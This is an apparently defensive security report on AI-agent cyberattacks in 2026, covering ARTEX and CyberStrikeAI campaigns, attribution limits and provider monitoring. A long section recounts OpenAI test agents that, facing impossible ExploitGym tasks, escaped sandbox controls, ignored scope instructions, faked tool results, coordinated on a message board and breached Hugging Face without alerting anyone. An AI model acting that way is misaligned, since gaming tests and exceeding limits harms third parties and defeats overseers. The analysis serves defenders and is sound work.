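The traces that revealed the use of AI agents in the attacks Unit 42 studied are also easy to remove. Faisal reports that the agents used distinctive section headers in every campaign and left notes about their reasoning in their scripts in more than half of the campaigns. An attacker who reads the report can instruct an agent to leave these out. Investigators may then classify that attacker's campaigns as the work of humans or ordinary automation.

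Even when the traces are there, a victim's logs rarely prove whether a person or an AI made the decisions. A burst of commands may come from an agent or from a simple script. A wordy comment in a script suggests that an AI wrote it, but a person may have chosen to run it. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* says that in another Unit 42 case, the attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used leading AI models. That claim is weak evidence by itself, because an extortionist benefits from sounding formidable. Unit 42 also found signs of several agents running in parallel and files that passed information between sessions, which are better evidence.

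AI developers' reports leave out other companies' models. Anthropic could not see any other AI that GTG-1002 might have used. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects a China-linked group of running an open-weight model inside compromised cloud environments. Groups that avoid monitoring by running models themselves will be underrepresented in developers' reports.

How well an attack is documented also depends partly on luck. The best evidence about the Taiwan and Mexico cases and Unit 42's DeepSeek case came from files or conversations that the attackers presumably meant to keep private. Attackers who are careless with their files may also be more willing to leave an agent unsupervised. If so, the best-documented attacks make AI campaigns look more autonomous than they usually are.

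Published reports are also biased towards exaggeration, because "the first autonomous attack" gets more attention than another break-in through an unpatched server. Security companies have good reason to look for AI in the incidents they investigate, and to mention it when they find it. It is hard to tell whether published reports overstate or understate the use of AI overall. A company that keeps its own incident statistics can avoid adding to the problem by recording AI involvement as "confirmed", "suspected" or "unknown". It can reserve "none" for cases where it has evidence that a person did the work.

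## Judging who can now run such operations

By December 2026, a person with little hacking skill could probably run fast, noisy AI attacks against many poorly protected organisations at once. There is much less evidence that such a person could run a covert campaign lasting months.

An attacker needs a capable model, an agent framework and some skill. Models have become cheap and frameworks free, and together they have lowered the skill needed to attack weak targets.

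### Models

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests, look for misuse and ban customers. These controls don't work on an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it. The lag between the best closed and open models is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have before attackers can use today's best hacking abilities without restrictions.

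AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between leading open-weight and closed models at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For each open-weight model, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
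| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex: 4 months behind | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5: 5 months behind |
| The Last Ones, the 32-step range | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5: almost 7 months behind | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5: more than 7 months behind |

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months on cyber, which is close to AISI's result for GLM-5.2 on the range.

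Range results are more relevant to long campaigns than short-task results, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and many short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for about 11 steps and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long task going. A better framework might fix a problem with sustaining long tasks, but it probably wouldn't fix a lack of hacking skill.

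OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. That forecast is shaky because, as AISI cautions, its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A model a few months behind the leader can also be much less capable. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model 4 months behind has a time horizon about 55% as long as the leader's, and a model 7 months behind has one about 36% as long.

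Price also affects who can run these operations. AISI calculates that, at the developers' advertised rates, a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One such run against each of 200 organisations would cost about $17,000, $9,200 or $238. DeepSeek V4-Pro made the least progress of these models on The Last Ones, but that matters little to an attacker looking for the weakest of the 200.

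Attackers seem to favour cheap models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX, a popular attack framework, and found mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. According to the FBI, attackers use these models because they are capable enough, cost little and have no observable guardrails against this kind of work.

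Attackers can also get access to closed models. The NCSC has pointed to illegal resellers of access to AI models. Greig reports that Amazon found groups with links to China stealing credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to search for more. Defenders therefore get less protection than the gap between open and closed models suggests, because some attackers will have access to a closed model on the day it comes out, at least until the developer notices.

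### ARTEX

ARTEX is a free framework for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its own network to find weaknesses. The operator describes a goal in words, and its agents pursue that goal against many targets in parallel. ARTEX works with almost any model.

| 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| July or August | ARTEX appears on the code-sharing site GitHub |
| August | Earliest malicious use that the FBI has traced |
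| 8 October | ARTEX comes off GitHub after reports of abuse |
| 22 October | The European Commission detects the first signs of an attack |
| 13 November | The FBI issues an alert about ARTEX |
| 19 November | The Commission confirms the attack |
| 5 December | The FBI widens its warning to similar frameworks |

The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) dates the tool's release to July, while Greig dates it to August. July fits the later events more easily, since the FBI has traced abuse back to at least August and The Hacker News says attackers adopted the tool within weeks. Either way, defenders had almost no time between the release and the first attacks.

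The developer, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as a Chinese security engineer, said on 8 October that malicious actors had abused the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. The tool kept spreading and remained easy to get after its removal from GitHub. A search of web-crawl data from 1 June to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal, at a rate of about 160 a day, compared with fewer than ten a day before. The count is a poor estimate of the number of attackers, because publicity about the attacks may have attracted many of these users and some are researchers or authorised testers.

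They could get it because others had already copied it. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. The alert also cites a smaller count than the crawl data, just over 1,600 exposed control panels in early November. The crawl data covered almost six months, so it may include many panels that had stopped running by then.

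### What attackers have done with ARTEX

The four best-known cases vary a lot in how far the attackers got:

| Target | Attacker | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korean financial institutions | Unidentified | Theft of about 67,000 people's personal information |
| Customers of ConnectWise, an IT-management software company | Storm-0940, which Microsoft calls aligned with the Chinese state | Attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 cloud tenants; privileged access in several attacks |
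| More than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries | Vapor Panda, a group based in China | Malware planted at nine |
| European Commission | Unidentified | More than ten days of disruption to personnel systems |

Targets far outnumber known successes. Vapor Panda planted malware at fewer than one in 20 of its targets, according to figures from the US security company CrowdStrike published in The Hacker News. Nine compromised organisations, possibly including foreign ministries, could still be very valuable to a spy. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that the group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model.

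Much of the concern about ARTEX is about its speed. In a November alert, the FBI said some intrusions went from first targeting a victim to privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft had reported the same figure in October for the ConnectWise attacks, and the FBI cites an outside source for it, so both reports probably rest on one observation. The ConnectWise attackers took over identities that the company's software used to reach its customers' systems, an advantage most attackers lack. Such speed may therefore be typical only of attacks through a trusted supplier.

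Even so, three hours is short enough for an attack to finish while a security team is away. A team that works from nine to five on weekdays is present for 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a three-hour attack that starts at a random time has about a 67% chance of taking place entirely while nobody is at work. Greig reports that ARTEX makes so many attempts that it sets off defenders' sensors, but that it moves too fast for many defenders to keep up. Those alerts are little help if nobody reads them until morning.

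The attack on the European Commission is harder to interpret. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" but didn't name the tool. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) cites a POLITICO report that CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber emergency team, had identified the tool as ARTEX. The disruption affected payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation, but the Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so its own response may have caused much of the disruption. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand, though the Commission had notified some affected individuals and the investigation was still open.

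The Commission's account also doesn't establish how long the attackers were inside. Defenders noticed the first signs on 22 October, but the attackers may have entered earlier. The ten days of disruption measure the harm rather than the dwell time.

Some incidents that people linked to ARTEX have no known connection to it. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365 and several large US banks, and US regulators grounded flights nationwide for hours. The FBI issued its alert during these events. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that, as of 17 November, no evidence tied the outages to ARTEX.

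### The FBI's December warning

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) treats ARTEX as one example of a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". "Super Intelligence" is the term that a Trump administration executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI, not a claim about how capable the attackers' models are.

The FBI dates the wider set of campaigns to at least October 2026, but AI-run attacks began earlier. In its November alert, the FBI traced abuse of ARTEX to August, and Unit 42 tracked similar campaigns from July.

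Most of the attacker activity described in the notice is reconnaissance and login attempts. The attackers looked for exposed services, mapped how login pages worked, and tested credentials. These early stages of an intrusion are well suited to automation because a program can repeat them against many organisations with little extra effort. The FBI says the frameworks also automate later stages, up to data theft, but the notice gives less detail about those.

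The FBI's notice has one clear advantage over Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, which contained no indicators of compromise. The notice lists 102 internet addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI also warned that cloud companies reassign addresses, so a match in a company's logs may not be a sign of an attack.

Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named no victims or attackers and announced no arrests. A few days earlier, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. It gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins, so nobody can use its statement to estimate how often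 these attacks succeed.

Operations described as "largely automated" can still involve people. The Hacker News writes that in the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs. That is the outlet's own summary, and it fits what investigators found in most earlier incidents. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, described even less human involvement, in operations that "run with minimal human intervention". Both descriptions can be true if a person chooses the targets at the start and reads the results at the end.

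### CyberStrikeAI and the other frameworks

Controlling ARTEX alone would achieve little, because attackers have alternatives. CISA and the NCSC each published a list of frameworks that attackers use. Together the lists name eight frameworks, and three of them, including ARTEX, appear on both.

One of the eight is CyberStrikeAI, another free penetration-testing framework. TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, found three servers that attackers had left exposed, with their tools, target lists and command histories still on them (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026). All three attackers had targeted organisations in Japan, but they relied on AI to very different degrees.

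| AI's role | Human's role | Length | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberStrikeAI ran the workflow with 44 agents | Used the platform | A short period in October 2026 | Tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan |
| Sped up planning and tool-building | Led the attack | 24 days in August and September 2026 | Stole land and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data in one intrusion |
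| Wrote tools and scripts | An experienced operator ran the campaigns | At least six campaigns between January and October 2026 | Targeted exposed network devices and servers |

The most automated of these operations was the shortest, and the attacker who operated longest used AI the least. Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the third attacker started before ARTEX existed. But the order is consistent with agents currently being better at working quickly through a list of targets than at sustaining an attack.

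TrendAI says 19 organisations were "subjected to validation activity", which means the agents checked whether suspected weaknesses were real. This alone doesn't mean the agents broke in. The framework can also handle later stages, including keeping access and stealing data, and it wrote a report in the same format for each organisation. Writing up findings used to take a person's time, so automating it lets one operator keep track of more targets.

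TrendAI found no evidence that the three operations shared an operator, and it doesn't know which models they used. It concluded overall that AI had given attackers a bigger workforce for "looking for unlocked doors". The attacker in the 24-day operation, for example, got in through a mapping server that still had its default password.

### What the NCSC saw by late November

The NCSC, which hears from many organisations, gives a broader picture than any single case. On 24 November it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) sets out its main observations:

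- None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and the agents' tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked.
- Compared with people working without such frameworks, the agents were faster, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run at scale.
- The activity was noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that this could change if future frameworks put more emphasis on stealth.

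The first point is reassuring only for organisations that have dealt with their known weaknesses. Many have tolerated some weaknesses because a human attacker was unlikely to find them. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes.

Suppose a company has 500 systems exposed to the internet and one of them has a serious weakness. A person with time to check 20 at random has a 4% chance of finding it. An agent that checks all 500 will find it if it can recognise the weakness. Fixing 90% of a company's weaknesses therefore protects it much less against an agent than against a person with limited time, because the agent will probably find whatever is left.

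The size of the rise is less clear. SiliconANGLE reported that in August, before the rise that the NCSC reported, CrowdStrike counted only about 4% more intrusions than a year earlier. The true increase was probably smaller, because that year's count included automated attacks that earlier counts had left out. CrowdStrike's explanation was that attackers were putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns. If both organisations are right, AI frameworks had little effect on the number of intrusions until the autumn, when free ones became widely available. But the NCSC and CrowdStrike count different things, and defenders who have just learned to recognise AI attacks will report more of them.

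The NCSC had forecast such a rise, saying that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit well with this forecast of more attacks on known flaws, but they are not evidence that agents have become good at attacking well-protected organisations.

The NCSC's post described some attacks that caused downtime and others that left a foothold for later activity by agents or people (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). A quick, noisy intrusion could therefore be the start of a slow, quiet campaign. A security team that blocks the noisy part and closes the case without checking for a foothold may miss the more dangerous attacker.

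### How much skill an operator needs

The research organisation RAND ran two relevant tests. In the first, novices and people with technical experience, in some cases in security, had eight hours to work on capture-the-flag challenges. AI help made no statistically significant difference, and people using the leading chatbots of August 2025 almost never solved the harder challenges.

In the second, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only to get around frozen processes.

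That is a large change in less than a year, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The later test used newer models and let them act as agents, while the earlier one used chatbots that could only advise. The results can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

The second test also included no novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could have got the same results. This is plausible, since their instructions were so simple. But a novice might not recognise a frozen process or know what to do about it. A novice attacking a real company would also have to choose a target, hide where the attack came from and use whatever the agent stole, none of which the test measured.

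The challenges also had no active defenders, which Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need. They conclude that unskilled people can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. Their evidence supports that claim much better than any claim about well-defended companies.

Researchers also saw one AI model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target system, which makes that run weaker evidence of the model's skill. Companies that clean up only part of a breach face a similar risk, because the next agent may not have to start from the beginning.

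CrowdStrike's report of 21 October covers four real attackers, two with sophisticated agent frameworks and two with simple ones. The two with simple frameworks still broke into "numerous organizations" (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to running such campaigns at scale is the token budget, meaning how much model use the attacker can pay for, and that engineering matters less. It expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the following 12 months.

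Other findings fit the idea that computing is a bottleneck, since they show attackers trying to steal it. Amazon found attackers stealing access to AI models to fund further theft, and the 24-day campaign in TrendAI's research was partly after AI services that would give the attacker cheap computing. But DeepSeek V4-Pro's price of $1.19 for 100 million tokens suggests that budget matters mainly to attackers who want a stronger model or a great many targets.

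The evidence that novices already run such operations is weaker than the evidence that they could. The FBI said in its November alert that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. But the operators investigators have named in the ARTEX cases, Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda, are established groups. Investigators may find it easier to identify a group they have followed for years than a newcomer, so the lack of named novices is only weak evidence that few exist.

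Skilled groups may also gain more than novices from the same tools. They can choose valuable targets, recognise a false result and take over when an agent gets stuck. Storm-0940's attack on a supplier gave its agents a route to thousands of potential victims, which a novice with the same copy of ARTEX would not have had.

### Many short intrusions, few signs of long ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns speed and volume. Besides the ARTEX attacks that took under three hours, CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers described an agent working for a group called Vault Panda that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds, SiliconANGLE reported. A company can learn from these cases how fast it has to respond, but very little about whether an agent could stay hidden in its network for half a year.

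ARTEX is also too new to have produced a documented long campaign. By early December 2026 it had been public for at most about five months, less than half as long as the second intruder stayed at OPM, so the lack of a documented campaign is very weak evidence that no campaign is under way.

Moses, of Amazon, described the operations his team studied as "sustained". But an operation can last a long time without staying long in any one place, as the example of stolen AI credentials paying for further theft shows. It can continue for months by breaking into a new victim every day, even if each victim removes it within hours. This takes hardly any stealth, and the only systems that have to keep running are the attacker's own, which nobody is trying to shut down from the inside.

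A long covert campaign requires nearly the opposite. The agent has to do little, avoid repeating failed attempts and keep its access while the network changes around it. The noise that the NCSC observed is an obstacle to this, although it may come more from how people have set up the current frameworks than from the limits of the models. ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI started as tools for authorised testing, where testers usually gain little by hiding. An attacker who wanted stealth could build a framework that works slowly and stops when something looks wrong, but there is no good public evidence on how well current models would perform in one.

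For now, the more plausible route to a long campaign is for agents to find the way in and people to decide what to do with it. Vapor Panda's campaign may have worked like this. Its agents could try more than 200 organisations in parallel, and nine are few enough for a team of human spies to handle themselves.

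## Learning from AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents picked the target themselves, without being told to break in, and kept working inside its production systems for more than two days.

In most known deliberate attacks, a person chose the targets, and it is often hard to tell whether the person or the AI made the later decisions. The July incident avoids that problem because it had no human attacker. It took place on the live systems of a company with customers and a security team. OpenAI kept the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, so investigators could look for the reasons behind each step.

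The incident is the best public evidence that agents can carry out an intrusion lasting several days without human direction. It is much weaker evidence of how often such intrusions will happen, because most of the agents ran on a strong unreleased model with safeguards off and, in some cases, budgets far beyond what OpenAI's customers can get.

### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden flag. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran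 on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some got past the controls that separated them from each other and from the internet.

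The agents set up a shared message board, which about 1,200 of them used. About 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never joined the board, but over 90% of those active on it during the attack took part.

Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar account. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags within hours of setting up the board. But the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating, so most of them apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked.

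The agents were wrong about the scorer, which did not read transcripts. An agent could have passed by submitting the generated flag, so hundreds of agents attacked a company to solve a problem that didn't exist. A company that holds nothing a sensible attacker would want could still be attacked by a misdirected agent.

The finding about motive is tentative because it comes from an AI's classification of 100 transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check that classification carefully. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions.

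In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the description of the agent as "rogue", arguing that someone had asked it to do something and it cheated to get it done. He is right that the agents were pursuing a goal they had been given, but their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back from particular actions and one refused to take part, but none tried to alert a human.

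### What the agents did inside Hugging Face

The intrusion covered every stage of a typical campaign:

| Stage | What the agents did |
| --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | 10 July: found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset |
| Initial access | 11 July: uploaded a malicious dataset that made a production server disclose secrets; about 11 hours later, ran commands on a server |
| Persistence | 11 July: set up a channel for controlling the compromised servers remotely |
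| Credential theft | 11–13 July: collected credentials for cloud services, the company VPN, code repositories and staff messaging |
| Lateral movement | 11–12 July: gained administrator-level access and spread to several internal clusters |
| Theft or disruption | By 13 July: copied private test data and four private code repositories |

OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. Published durations for the whole incident vary with the chosen starting point. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions spanning four and a half days, but these include preparation on other companies' systems. The first confirmed disclosure from a Hugging Face server came early on 11 July, about two and a half days before the last recorded action.

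Some of the agents' steps were less impressive than OpenAI's description of the targets as "hardened production environments" suggests. The agents found previously unknown flaws, but they also relied on credentials that people had left in public. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they gained control of several clusters through one shared account that someone had mistakenly given full administrator rights. Fixing that account would have made the agents' access much less useful, though it would not have kept them out.

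The agents also passed work on when their budgets ran low. The agent that started the message board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated hundreds of others and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. This is evidence that a campaign can outlast any single agent's run if the agents keep good shared records.

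The agents were less good at judging what was worth doing. Wijk and colleagues found that they often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. Some experiments permanently disabled the agents that ran them. The agents also let each other veto risky actions, but one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. A human operator might have caught some of these mistakes.

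One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an attack that another agent had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face production server, though its attempts to get wider access failed. This matters for companies worried about models that people can already buy, because a released model with its safeguards off could follow a route that a more persistent model had found. It is unclear whether Sol agents would have found that route on their own.

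### How the two companies noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that connecting several of these alerts revealed the intrusion. According to noze's summary of the company's later timeline, several tools had raised alerts, but nobody gave them a high enough priority, so the full picture didn't emerge during the attack. The two accounts can both be true if the alerts were connected late.

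Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Hugging Face's response only partly explains why the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. Activity had already dropped sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

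The agents often worked around automated checks that blocked their next step, but they made little effort to hide from people and rarely considered whether a human might notice them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, although these were small tests of a way to fool the scorer. The incident therefore shows that noisy agents can get far before anyone stops them, but it doesn't show that agents can run a covert campaign.

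Hugging Face could tell that an agent was responsible, but not whose. In its 16 July disclosure, the company considered whether an attacker had bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an unrestricted open-weight model, but neither was correct. Even a victim with excellent logs may be unable to tell whether an intrusion is a crime or another company's experiment gone wrong.

During Hugging Face's investigation, commercial AI services refused to analyse the attack commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and says this let it finish in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

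OpenAI had missed several chances to intervene earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting disallowed internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it.

On 5 July, after a shared service failed, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way onto the internet. Blocking the first route had not changed the agents' impossible tasks or their tendency to look for a way around them.

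An alert on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, finally led the company to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some of the agents had regained administrator access using material left over from earlier activity. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. By then, the agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for a week.

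### Harm and changes

The known harm was small compared with the access the agents had. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to security tests. The four code repositories in OpenAI's account belonged to Hugging Face itself, not to its customers. The agents also changed one private repository, but nothing they wrote reached a released product. The Decoder adds that the agents compromised credentials on four other platforms.

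The limited damage is only weakly reassuring, because it depended partly on the agents' goals. They held administrator rights and production credentials, which a spy or extortionist would have used differently. Hugging Face still had to rebuild compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators.

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It has since tightened network restrictions and extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and tests of its leading models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but responders received an alert in June and let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more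 than the extra alerts.

OpenAI also found a likely cause in the model's training. Some tasks were broken, and the training rewarded agents that got around the problem by probing their environment. The model did this more often as one training run went on. A company that buys a finished model can't inspect its training, so it should test how the model behaves when a task is impossible.

### Other developers and the regulators

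Anthropic has disclosed three intrusions that happened differently. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were taking part in security exercises hosted by a third party. The instructions described the setting as an offline simulation, but it was connected to the internet, and the models accessed real organisations' systems. There is much less reason to hold back from attacking targets described as simulated, so these cases are better evidence of careless test design than of agents knowingly exceeding their orders.

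Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Across the developers' cases, most break-ins relied on basic methods such as using exposed credentials. The OpenAI incident was unusual because it involved a large group of cooperating agents and previously unknown software flaws. Siddik cautions that the OpenAI and Anthropic cases don't show how often such incidents occur. Any count also depends on what developers notice and choose to publish.

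Responsibility for these intrusions is unsettled. Schneier on Security asks why the US authorities haven't charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped its lab. Prosecutors would have difficulty proving intent, because OpenAI didn't mean for its agents to enter Hugging Face. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act.

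### Do newer models stay within their limits?

Results from two later sets of tests seem to conflict on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within authorised limits. In OpenAI's follow-up test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulations, Astra sometimes attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which compromise a supplier or shared software to reach the real target.

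| AISI's instructions about the internet | Runs with an attempted supply-chain attack | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission not stated | 60 of 499 | 12% |
| Use forbidden | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

Both results can be true because the tests measured different things. OpenAI counted how often a model went beyond an authorised target. AISI's higher figure comes from runs that didn't state whether an action was allowed, so Astra had to infer what its user would permit. When AISI stated the limit, attempts fell by a factor of 30, to a rate close to OpenAI's.

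The remaining gap between 0.4% and zero could easily be due to chance. If Astra's true rate were 0.4%, a test with 100 cases would find no violations about two-thirds of the time. A score of zero is good evidence that violations are uncommon under the tested conditions, but it doesn't prove that they never happen.

Rare violations also matter more when a company runs many agents. In 20,000 runs, a company would expect about 80 attempts at a rate of 0.4% and about 2,400 at 12%. These figures are not forecasts, because everyday office tasks probably give agents far less reason to attack a supplier than AISI's scenarios did. But in July, the discoveries of a few agents drew in hundreds of others.

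Clear limits are not enough for every model either. The ExploitGym instructions told the agents which flaw to use, and the research model ignored them when it could not otherwise succeed. Astra's better results may reflect improved training, clearer instructions or easier tasks. OpenAI found that production instructions and software can cut infrastructure attacks in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the set-up has a large effect.

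### What companies running their own agents should do

Most companies will never test an agent's hacking skills, but many will give agents tasks that have something wrong with them. In May, in one of OpenAI's early warning cases, an agent was only supposed to complete a spreadsheet. It couldn't open some linked files, so it tried to break through a shared service to reach the internet.

The easiest precaution is to list the systems an agent may use and explicitly forbid all others. AISI's results suggest that this change can prevent most violations by a model like Astra. The instructions should also cover what to do when a task can't be done. Some agents in July thought about reporting exposed credentials but saw no way to reach a human. A company should therefore give its agents a reporting channel and treat a well-explained failure as an acceptable result.

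Network controls have to work even if the agent ignores its instructions. OpenAI had blocked direct internet access, but its agents shared a service and a credential, which gave them a way to communicate and a route to the internet. Giving each agent its own credential with narrow permissions would limit what it can do and make its actions easier to trace. Companies should store logs where agents can't change them, since agents in July faked some of the results in their transcripts.

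Longer runs need closer supervision. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked, so a company could require human approval before giving more time to an agent that has made no progress. It should also name someone with the authority to stop every related run at once, and agree in advance that crossing a network boundary is enough reason to do so. On 27 June OpenAI's responders had traced the activity to the right test, and such a rule would have required them to stop it.

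## Judging what AI providers can see and stop

An AI provider can sometimes discover an attack that the victim has missed, because the attacker's instructions pass through the provider's systems. Anthropic discovered GTG-1002's espionage campaign this way in September 2025, but by the time it finished investigating, the attackers had broken into a handful of organisations. Provider monitoring makes some attacks harder and stops others partway through, but security leaders can't rely on it to warn them before damage is done.

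### The layers of provider monitoring

| Layer | What it needs to see | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal by the model | The request and the conversation so far | A false explanation can make a harmful task look legitimate |
| Automated screening of a session | Requests, answers and the agent's actions | Many steps of an attack are also normal security work |
| Linking of sessions and accounts | Records from different times, and signs that accounts belong together | The provider may not keep the records |
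| Human investigation | The linked records | Takes days |
| Suspension | Which accounts the attacker uses | Leaves the attacker's back doors in place |
| Warning to victims | The target's name and someone to contact there | May come after the theft |

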